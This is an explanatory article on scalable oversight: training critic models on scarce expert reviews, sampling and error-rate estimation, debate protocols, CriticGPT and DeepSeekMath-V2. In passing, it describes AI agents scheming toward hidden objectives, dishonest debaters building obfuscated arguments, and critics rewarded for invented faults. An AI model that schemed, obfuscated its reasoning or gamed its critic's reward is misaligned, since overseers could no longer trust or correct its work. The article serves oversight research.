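# Critic models trained on human reviews to flag outputs they cannot verify

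## Why careful human review cannot cover every output

Scalable oversight covers methods for judging AI outputs reliably when direct human checking is too hard or too expensive. In one such method, human experts write a limited number of slow, careful reviews, and developers train a second AI model, the critic, to imitate those reviews. The critic then checks the outputs that no expert has time to read. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reports bugs in code, is an early example.

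Suppose a language model writes a 200-step mathematical proof that would take a mathematician a full working day to check. The model is the generator, and the mathematician's check is the expert review, which the critic learns to imitate. Each step is a subtask, meaning a part of a larger piece of work that a reviewer can judge separately, like one small edit in a large program change. The critic reads the proof and gives each step one of three verdicts: pass, error found, or cannot verify. An "error found" verdict comes with a critique, a written account of what is wrong and where. A "cannot verify" verdict, or cannot-verify flag, means that the critic found no definite error but cannot rule one out. Such a step is a good candidate for escalation, in which a stronger critic or a human expert takes it over.

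### The cost of an expert review

A day is a low estimate for checking 200 steps. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators graded AI-written solutions to olympiad problems step by step. Grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step, including three rounds of review after the first annotation. At that rate, the 200-step proof would take more than 53 hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that wrote the solutions, took at most 15 minutes per solution, while grading took people two and a half hours per solution on average.

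The gap widens when generators work in bulk. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. One expert reading a manuscript a day would need about three working years to read them all, and one of the papers is 199 pages long. Computers can do some of the checking. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every inference, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Human readers have to check the rest. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

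The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that human attention is finite and will not be able to separate signal from noise when proofs are mass-produced. They conclude that this mass production pollutes mathematics. People who build critics generally accept the premise about attention without accepting the conclusion, and want to help reviewers check more with the attention they have.

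Software engineers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its model Claude had written most of it. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they do measure how much reviewers have to read. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that many changes get "skims rather than deep reads", and that only 16% received substantive comments before the company introduced an AI reviewer, compared with 54% afterwards.

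Skimming is a poor substitute for careful review because a capable generator's wrong work tends to look right. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI at first believed the model's attempt on the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

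### Costly outputs and outputs beyond any expert

An expert can check the 200-step proof, but doing so takes a lot of time and effort. Other outputs might be impossible for any expert to check, however long they had, such as a proof that rests on ideas no living mathematician can follow. The term "scalable oversight" covers both situations, but its standard definitions differ in whether they emphasize the reviewers' limited time or their limited ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites one of each. The definition from 2016 concerns the effective use of limited amounts of human oversight. The later one, from Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), concerns systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

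Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty exceeds what experts can understand. Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, likewise treats the cost of oversight as more central than the limits of expert understanding. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses an intermediate case, in which a task is too broad for any single expert but several specialists can each rule out some wrong answers.

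When expert review is possible but expensive, a developer can pay for a review of any given output and use such reviews to train the critic and measure how often it is right. When no expert can judge an output, the critic has no review to learn from, and the developer cannot directly count its mistakes. Researchers can only approximate this second situation. Anthropic's 2022 design uses tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists cannot, so researchers can use the specialists' answers to check whether a method helped the non-specialists. In a first trial on two question-answering tests, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

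### Why checking can be easier than producing

A model may be able to usefully check work that it could not have produced, because many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand means trying one candidate after another, but someone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in under a minute. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring as one example of this "verification asymmetry".

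Models can also learn the easier job of checking an answer without learning the harder job of producing one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. To check a proposed trip, one confirms that it includes every point once and that each hop follows an existing link, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a trip. The experimenters trained small language models on pairs of trips, one valid and one invalid, and the models learned to tell them apart but not to produce valid ones.

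A critic can also find an error in a proof without knowing how to prove the theorem, because a single bad step is enough to break the proof. Confirming an error that someone else has located is easier still. Anthropic describes a one-line code change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The fault was easy to miss but obvious once the AI reviewer had pointed it out. A critique that locates the error is therefore more useful to an expert than a bare "wrong", because it can turn a day's search into a few minutes of confirmation.

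The advantage has limits, and several of them bear directly on critics.

Justifiably passing a proof is much harder than finding a fault in it, because all 200 steps must be sound and no necessary step can be missing. Omissions are especially hard to catch. If a proof covers even numbers but forgets odd ones, no individual line is false, and the critic has to list all the cases itself before it can notice the gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes a related observation about models that list every acceptable answer to a problem. They have to generate the answers instead of just recognizing whether a given one is acceptable, and they leave some out without saying so.

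For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one, and may even be harder. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, suggest that computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, may be as easy as checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a case where producing is easier. A generator asked for two networks that differ in structure can draw one with three links and one with four. A checker must handle any pair, including two large networks with equal numbers of links that may be the same network relabelled. In general, producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because the generator needs only one, but the checker must still tell borderline cases apart.

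Mistakes are also harder to catch when the generator is stronger. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models both as generators and as checkers, on problems with known answers. Stronger generators gave fewer wrong answers, but the checkers caught a substantially smaller share of them.

A weak critic may detect very few errors. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics on their olympiad solutions and found that the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. Judging from its published scores, one of these, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught only about 10% of the faulty ones. The best critic, GPT-5, averaged about 87% across sound and faulty steps. Critics have improved since 2025, but so have the generators they check.

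Asking several critics does not settle whether an output is correct either. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes giving promising AI-written arguments to two or three other models and asking them to find what is wrong. Their objections often save him time, but he does not let their agreement decide whether an argument is correct, and he reads it himself afterwards.

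### Recall, precision and coverage

Three numbers describe how well a critic does. Suppose that 10 of the 200 steps in the proof contain real errors and that the critic returns these verdicts:

| Verdict | Steps | Steps with a real error |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 172 | 1 |
| Error found | 8 | 6 |
| Cannot verify | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 10 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Coverage is the share of outputs on which the critic gives a definite verdict, either pass or error found. Here that is 180 of 200 steps, or 90%. (Papers that count a correct answer as the "positive" result call recall in this sense the true negative rate.)

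None of these numbers is enough on its own. A critic that reported an error in every step would have 100% recall but 5% precision, while one that reported only its surest finding might have 100% precision but 10% recall. If an expert checks the 8 reported errors and the 20 steps flagged as cannot-verify, she reads 28 steps instead of 200, which takes a little over an hour of her eight-hour day, and only one error gets through. If the critic passed those 20 steps instead of flagging them, four errors would get through.

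Precision and recall can differ widely, as in Anthropic's automated code review. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, which suggests high precision, although they may not have examined every finding. In a separate analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, the company estimated that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The company's earlier checks had already missed those bugs, so recall may well be higher on ordinary bugs.

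### Human feedback and reward models

Developers already use models trained to imitate human judgement when they train generators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the generator's outputs, and a training algorithm makes the generator more likely to produce the kind they prefer. People only need to judge answers, not write them, so RLHF also relies on checking being easier than producing.

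People cannot rate the millions of outputs that training requires, so developers usually fit a reward model to a smaller set of human comparisons. A reward model takes an output and returns a score, *r*. In the usual form, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so if A scores 2 points higher, a person prefers it about 88% of the time. Developers then train the generator to get high scores. Unlike a reward model, a critic names the faulty step and explains the fault, which an expert can confirm or reject. Developers can still turn the critic's judgments into a score and train a generator on it, but then errors the critic misses do not lower the generator's score.

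### Three problems for a critic

The method has to work with few reviews. In a hundred expert days, experts can review a hundred proofs. This gives 20,000 graded steps but, at 10 errors per proof, only 1,000 errors. These errors fall into many types, each with a common cause or form, such as a missing case or a theorem applied outside its conditions. Some types will appear hundreds of times in the sample and others once or twice. The developer has to decide which steps experts should review and how to get the most out of each review.

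The critic also needs a way to report that it cannot rule out an error. A mathematician who cannot follow a step in a proof will normally note that in the review. A critic trained only on the labels "right" and "wrong" has to give one of them even without evidence for either, and the reader cannot tell when the verdict is a guess.

The critic may also have a blind spot for a type of mistake that none of the reviewed proofs contained, and miss it however often it is run. A pass on a step with such a mistake looks exactly like a pass on a sound step.

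## Reviewing a sample of subtasks

Experts who review a sample of subtasks can measure how often a generator makes mistakes, and a critic can learn from their reviews. But the experts usually cannot certify a particular output this way, because one flaw in a subtask they did not review may ruin the whole output.

### Oversight on a budget

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the underlying problem years before language models could write long proofs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score, or reward, after every attempt at a task. Christiano proposed "semi-supervised" reinforcement learning for cases where working out the true reward every time would take too many resources. The trainer computes it for only some attempts, but the program has to do well by the true reward on all of them. The trainer can also have a reward model score the other attempts.

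*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a version of this works. The researchers fitted a reward model to non-experts' comparisons of short segments of a program's behavior. Programs trained on the reward model's scores learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots, while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the programs' interactions with their environments.

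In his 2024 essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris argues that when a developer oversees many AI actions, the human effort budgeted for each action determines how subtle a flaw the overseers can find. Better oversight methods give higher quality for the same human time. He distinguishes between producing too few labels (the judgements used for training) and producing them too late, for example when an agent has to wait for approval before continuing. He suggests that if large models turn out to learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

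Relying on a critic for cases that nobody can evaluate takes what the blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* calls a "leap of faith on generalization". If experts can still review some cases, having them review a sample shows how far to trust the critic.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose one step of a 200-step proof is flawed and an expert reviews 20 steps chosen at random. The flawed step will be among the 180 unread ones 90% of the time. If several steps are flawed, the chance that the sample misses them all is (180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × …, with one factor for each flawed step.

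| Flawed steps out of 200 | Chance that 20 random reviews miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 26 | 5% |

A clean sample therefore rules out very little. If only one of the 200 steps is flawed, the expert would have to read 190 of them to have a 95% chance of catching it.

Sampling works much better for estimating error rates. Suppose a generator writes 500 such proofs, totaling 100,000 steps, and experts review a random 2,000 of these steps. If they find 100 flaws, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either way. The width of that interval depends on the number of steps reviewed and hardly at all on the size of the batch.

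Even a low error rate per step does not make individual proofs trustworthy. If 0.5% of steps are flawed and the flaws occur independently, about 63% of 200-step proofs contain at least one flawed step.

The interval of one point also assumes that each reviewed step adds independent information. Steps from the same problem often share errors, so reviewing ten whole proofs is less informative than reviewing 2,000 steps from across the batch. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) studied how the soundness of steps in mathematical solutions depends on features such as their type and position. When they accounted for steps sharing a problem, their standard errors grew by a factor of 3 to 3.5. A factor of three here would widen the interval from one point to three points either way. Spreading the sample over many proofs avoids most of this loss, but experts then have to read enough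 of each proof to understand the one step they are judging, so they review fewer steps a day.

A spot check can certify an output whose conclusion does not depend on every part being right. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements behind it are wrong. Suppose a conclusion follows from many separate judgements and would survive errors in any 10% of them. It can be wrong only if more than 10% of the judgements are wrong, and in that case 44 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing every error, however many judgements there are. A literature review that counts how many of 200 studies support a claim may tolerate this many errors, but a proof in which every step is necessary tolerates none. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust where possible, for instance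 by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

### Random, stratified and critic-chosen samples

In a simple random sample, every step has the same chance of review, so the share of flawed steps in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the batch. But if 5% of steps are flawed, experts spend most of their time on sound ones, which teach a critic less about what errors look like. The sample may also miss rare error types. A type that affects one step in 10,000 is absent from a sample of 2,000 about 82% of the time, so random audits are limited as a way to find new error types.

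A stratified sample draws separately from groups of steps. Suppose that 90% of the steps in the batch are routine algebra and 10% apply a theorem from elsewhere. Experts review 500 of each and find flaws in 2% of the algebra and 20% of the theorem applications. This gives the critic many more examples of misapplied theorems than a random sample of the same size would. But the sample's error rate of 11% (110 of 1,000 steps) overstates the batch's rate almost threefold. Weighting each group by its share of the batch gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

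The critic can also choose the sample, typically by picking the steps it is least certain about. Experts then review the cases where their answer is most likely to change the critic's. But this makes the share of flawed steps in the sample even less representative, and it leaves out the mistakes the critic makes confidently. If the critic is sure that a proof with a missing case is complete, no expert sees that proof, and the next round of training has no data to correct the error.

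*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) removes the bias from the estimated error rate by giving every item some chance of expert review. For each item, the estimate starts with a cheap rating *G*. If an expert also provides a rating *H*, the estimate adds the correction (*H* − *G*)/π, where π is the item's chance of review. If a step with a 1-in-50 chance is reviewed, the difference between its ratings is therefore multiplied by 50 to account for similar steps that weren't reviewed. The method fails for any step that has no chance of review.

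They also work out the best π, the chance that an expert reviews an item. It should be proportional to the square root of the critic's expected squared error on that item, up to a threshold above which an expert should always review it. The savings are largest when some items are much harder than others. The developer has to estimate where the critic goes wrong before collecting many expert ratings. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses a similar approach to label a whole dataset and guarantees that the overall error will probably stay below a chosen limit. Its savings also depend on a good measure of the model's uncertainty.

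### Correcting a critic's error rate

Experts can review a small random sample of subtasks and combine their reviews with a critic's verdicts on the whole batch. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard method. The critic's verdicts provide a first estimate, and comparing them with the experts' reviews of the sample shows how far off that estimate is.

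Suppose that the critic reads all 100,000 steps and reports errors in 4.3% of them (counting a cannot-verify flag as no error reported). On the 2,000 randomly chosen steps that experts also review, the verdicts compare as follows:

| | Experts: flawed | Experts: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Critic reports an error | 60 | 20 |
| Critic reports no error | 40 | 1,880 |

The critic's rate on these steps is 80 in 2,000, or 4.0%, and the experts' rate is 5.0%. The critic's rate is one percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate for the batch is 4.3% + 1.0% = 5.3%.

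The 95% interval for this estimate is ±1.96 × √(*d*/*n* + *f*/*N*), where *n* is the 2,000 reviewed steps, *N* is the 100,000 steps in the batch, *f* is the variance of the critic's verdicts, and *d* is the variance of the difference between critic and expert. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives that, for yes-or-no verdicts, *d* equals the share of steps on which the two disagree minus the square of the gap between their rates. In the example, *d* is 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299, and the interval is ±0.77 percentage points. With the expert reviews alone, the interval would be ±0.96 points, and narrowing it to ±0.77 would take about 3,100 reviews.

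A better critic saves more expert reviews. If it caught 90 of the 100 flaws and raised 10 false alarms, the interval would shrink to about 0.46 points, as narrow as roughly 8,700 expert reviews would make it.

Without the correction, a cheap rater can be badly wrong on average. Murugaboopathy and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps that people had already judged. The model rated 83.1% of them correct, compared with 91.3% for the human labels, nearly doubling the apparent error rate. Grading more steps would not have helped, because the model was consistently too strict. When the researchers told the model about its bias and had it regrade a further 1,000 steps, the gap on those steps fell from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9. The model became less strict but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

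A weak critic can also make the estimate worse. According to the 2025 paper on cost-optimal evaluation, critics that cost almost nothing to run help only if their mean squared error is below the variance of the expert ratings. If 5% of steps are flawed, that variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. A critic that passes every step agrees with the experts on 95% of them, but its mean squared error is 5%, which is too high to help. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by adjusting how much weight the predictions get in the estimate, down to zero if necessary.

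The calculation assumes that the critic did not train on the reviews that measure its bias. If it did, it will agree with them unusually often and look more accurate than it is. Setting some reviews aside solves this but leaves fewer for training. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) avoid this tradeoff by training several versions of the predictor, each on part of the reviews, and measuring each version's errors on the rest. This gave more precise estimates than permanently setting some reviews aside.

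### A few careful labels or many cheap ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few careful reviews or many quick ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, ran the kind of experiment that Shlegeris had called for. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. Correct labels cost one unit of an invented currency each. Weak labels, which came from a much smaller model, cost a tenth of a unit. The model trained on weak labels first and correct ones afterwards. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three tests:

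| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget, since a handful of correct ones could not teach the task. When the budget was large, it was best to buy only correct labels. In between, a mixture beat either kind alone, because the weak labels produced most of the improvement and then stopped helping.

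Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On another test, 256 or 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what a 70B version knew but did not reliably bring out what the 8B model knew. This fits Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of stronger models might buy fewer and better labels, although Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on scale weak. The tests were short questions that the models had largely learned to answer before the experiment. To find a subtle gap in a research proof, a model may need labels that do more than remind it what the task is.

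Human judgements can differ in form as well as in how carefully they are made. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats splitting a budget between types of judgement as an optimization problem. It uses a small initial set of labels to find the split that gives the most precise final estimate.

A newer paper, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), studies the case where experts can judge outputs well but have time to review only a few. A strong Claude model played the expert, and a weaker model learned to imitate the expert's written reviews, then supervised training in the expert's place. On plans for AI safety experiments, this matched the results of training directly on the expert's scores while using a tenth as many expert reviews. On short stories, it recovered about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer reviews.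 The written explanations mattered, because a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores was much less reliable than one trained on the written reviews once another model was trained against it.

Even with these reductions, the runs needed many expert reviews. The one that needed the fewest began with 3,000, which would take a single human expert more than twelve working years at one review a day. The "expert" in these runs was itself a language model, and its judgements may be easier for another language model to imitate than a mathematician's.

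The evidence that a critic should choose its own training examples is mixed. Mallen and Belrose found that labelling the most uncertain cases raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, a gain about the size of the error margins, and made no difference at 1,025 or 4,097. Ye and Benton found that random examples worked about as well as those on which the grader's scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. However, they chose from only about 100 examples at a time, and careful selection has much more room to help in a batch of 100,000 steps.

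### When sound parts do not make a sound whole

Experts can judge every reviewed part correctly and still miss what is wrong with the whole. Suppose step 40 of a proof establishes a result for positive numbers, and step 150 applies it to a quantity that can be zero. An expert who sees only step 150, with the earlier result quoted without that condition, has no reason to object. In software, code added in one change may return a distance in meters while code added in another treats it as feet. Developers can add subtasks that check these connections, such as whether each step uses earlier results only where they hold. But 200 steps form 19,900 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more steps.

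Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a broader version of this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make their successors safe. At each stage, people and agents combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

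Their argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment reveals about an AI system's behavior in the real world. Researchers cannot safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or deliberately flawed smaller models. Someone then has to judge how relevant those substitutes are.

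The second example is combining correlated evidence. Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 10%. Experts could review every study, find that each one follows from its stated assumptions, and still not notice that all ten share an assumption.

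Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch in AI research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to make the same mistakes, and they produce so much work that correlations become harder to trace. Eventually they may use arguments that no human can follow.

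Most sciences correct their errors over time as later results expose them. Here, an overconfident assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, so the agents have to do the fuzzy tasks well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train them for this. One is to train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can confirm that it has without being able to judge the hard tasks. The other is scalable oversight, which often involves breaking the work into subtasks. Some subtasks will still need judgements on which experts disagree, and existing methods do not handle correlated evidence when they combine the answers.

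The argument is weaker for proofs and code, which the paper classes as "crisp" tasks with clear standards. A reviewer can often settle whether a proof step follows. The paper also concedes that breaking up a fuzzy task is useful whenever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and it leaves open how often they are. Its evidence that errors will go unnoticed is mostly indirect, because people have already caught the failures it cites in current models. But the point about shared assumptions would hold even if every critic and expert judged each piece correctly.

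### Debates that need few human judgements

Earlier work on debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a judge, provides part of a reply. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) ask how little human judgement debate can need. One of their examples is an AI-written contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but it is too expensive to have experts read the whole document to produce one training label.

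In the simplest version, the first model writes its entire argument step by step. The second model either accepts the argument or marks one step as wrong, and a person judges only that step. A random sample of 20 steps would miss a single flaw among 200 nine times out of ten, but if the second model can find the flaw, a person needs to check only one step. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The method is "doubly efficient" because an honest model needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the judge needs far less.

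A second version allows for people who disagree. In the paper's example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that three in four people would agree about the flaw. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if close to three quarters of them agree. The proof for this version requires that small changes in people's answers have only a limited effect on the final result. If a shift of one percentage point in every answer moves the probability of the final result by at most *K* points, the number of judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument.

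The number of judgements can be constant and still very large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol's constants require roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect differences of less than a fifth of a percentage point. The theorem shows how the work required grows with length, and a practical version would have to use much rougher estimates.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of a debate that the judge has to read when the answers are certain. For a computation of *s* elementary logical operations, log₂(*s*) + 3 bits are enough. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits, with 20 to locate the alleged error and three to give the disputed output and its two inputs.

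Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold. Their alternative uses a single model and a few spot checks, but it works only for robust computations or for sources of judgement with a special mathematical structure. A dishonest debater may also construct an argument whose flaw is too hard for its opponent to find, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

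Debate therefore addresses the concern about quantity better than the one about quality. It can handle raters who disagree at random, but if most raters share a mistaken view, asking more raters only measures that view more precisely. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions. Its method also requires an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time.

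Correlated evidence is even harder to handle, because these debates test a chain of steps, while a safety assessment requires weighing many uncertain findings together. If one debater claims that ten studies are independent, the opponent could name an assumption they share. An expert would then know to consider that assumption, but would still have to judge how likely it is to be false.

Bowkis and colleagues propose reducing the amount of evidence anyone has to combine. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what it had learned. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. Experts could review these few studies in full, and there would be fewer hidden connections between them. But the experts would still be relying on the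 original conclusions, and the new studies could perfectly reproduce a shared mistake.

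## How a critic is trained on expert reviews

After experts review a sample of outputs, the developer uses their reviews to build a critic. The developer can put a few reviews, or grading guidelines based on them, into a language model's prompt and ask the model to judge new outputs in the same way. Ye and Benton tried this, using a stronger model in place of the expert. Training a generator on the prompted grader's scores produced at most about 35% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it reproduces the reviews, worked much better.

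A drawback of fine-tuning is that it teaches the critic to reproduce the one review in its training data, though experts could review the same proof well in many ways. Developers therefore often add reinforcement learning, which can reward a good critique in any wording, but they must then decide how to score critiques. CriticGPT's score came from a prediction of how people would rate the critique. The critic in DeepSeekMath-V2, a later system for mathematical proofs, was at first scored on its agreement with an expert's grade.

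### CriticGPT and planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT takes a programming question and a model-written answer, quotes parts of the code, and comments on what is wrong with each. Current models are far more capable, but later critics still use many of the same steps.

First, contractors edited Python code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle error, then explained the error as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, a function that should return several separate empty lists was changed to return the same list several times, so changing one changes them all. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the edited code, and were told to plant bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

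Planting bugs gives the raters something definite to look for. A rater who reads a critique of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is justified or whether the critique missed something serious. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug to learn from. Raters agreed with each other much more often when they could refer to a known bug. Critics trained without any planted bugs did far worse in an automated evaluation.

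Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own explanation. The contractor recorded whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem, or included a nitpick (a trivial complaint), and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 7. The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

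### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

A long critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but it is also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff with a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search. The procedure forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting some of the code, and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and forces the critic to add another comment to each. Four rounds of this produce 28 candidate critiques. The procedure then picks the one with the highest value of

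*reward model score* + *b* × *number of quoted passages*,

where *b* is a bonus that the developer sets. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The developer can therefore choose between higher recall and higher precision without retraining the critic.

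The team compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. On code with planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. Its advantage was smaller on naturally occurring bugs that a person had already caught:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
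|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a contractor | 62.8% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT's help or a contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT with a prompt asking for a critique | 62.7% |

The numbers of bugs caught are stronger evidence than the preference rates. The raters came from the same pool of contractors as those whose ratings had trained the critic, so a high preference rate partly reflects CriticGPT's training on this group's preferences. Raters can judge more objectively whether a critique caught a planted bug. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT caught even without the search procedure.

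In tests where contractors worked with CriticGPT, they started from its comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing bugs the model had invented.

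OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they put precision ahead of recall because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value of

*P*(correct) × *benefit* − *cost of checking* − *P*(incorrect) × *cost of a false alarm*.

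Suppose a real finding saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm loses the equivalent of another ten minutes in time and trust. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. A comment on a minor point of style that would save one minute is never worth making, even if it is certain to be correct.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and experts' scores

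CriticGPT learned from contractors' comparisons of critiques, while *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started from experts' scores of the proofs being critiqued. The Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a language model write and repeatedly revise solutions. Mathematicians then scored a random selection of these proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap.

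The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and ends with a score. Provided the analysis has the required format, its reward is

1 − |*predicted score* − *expert score*|.

If the expert scored the proof 0, the critic receives a reward of 1 for predicting 0, 0.5 for predicting 0.5, and 0 for predicting 1. There is no extra reward for expressing uncertainty.

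This reward ignores everything in the analysis except the score. Suppose a proof omits a necessary case at step 150, so the expert gives it 0. The critic falsely reports that step 12 divides by zero and also gives the proof 0. The critic earns the full reward of 1, just as it would for finding the missing case. Training therefore does not discourage invented faults, as long as the critic can tell from other signs that the proof is probably bad.

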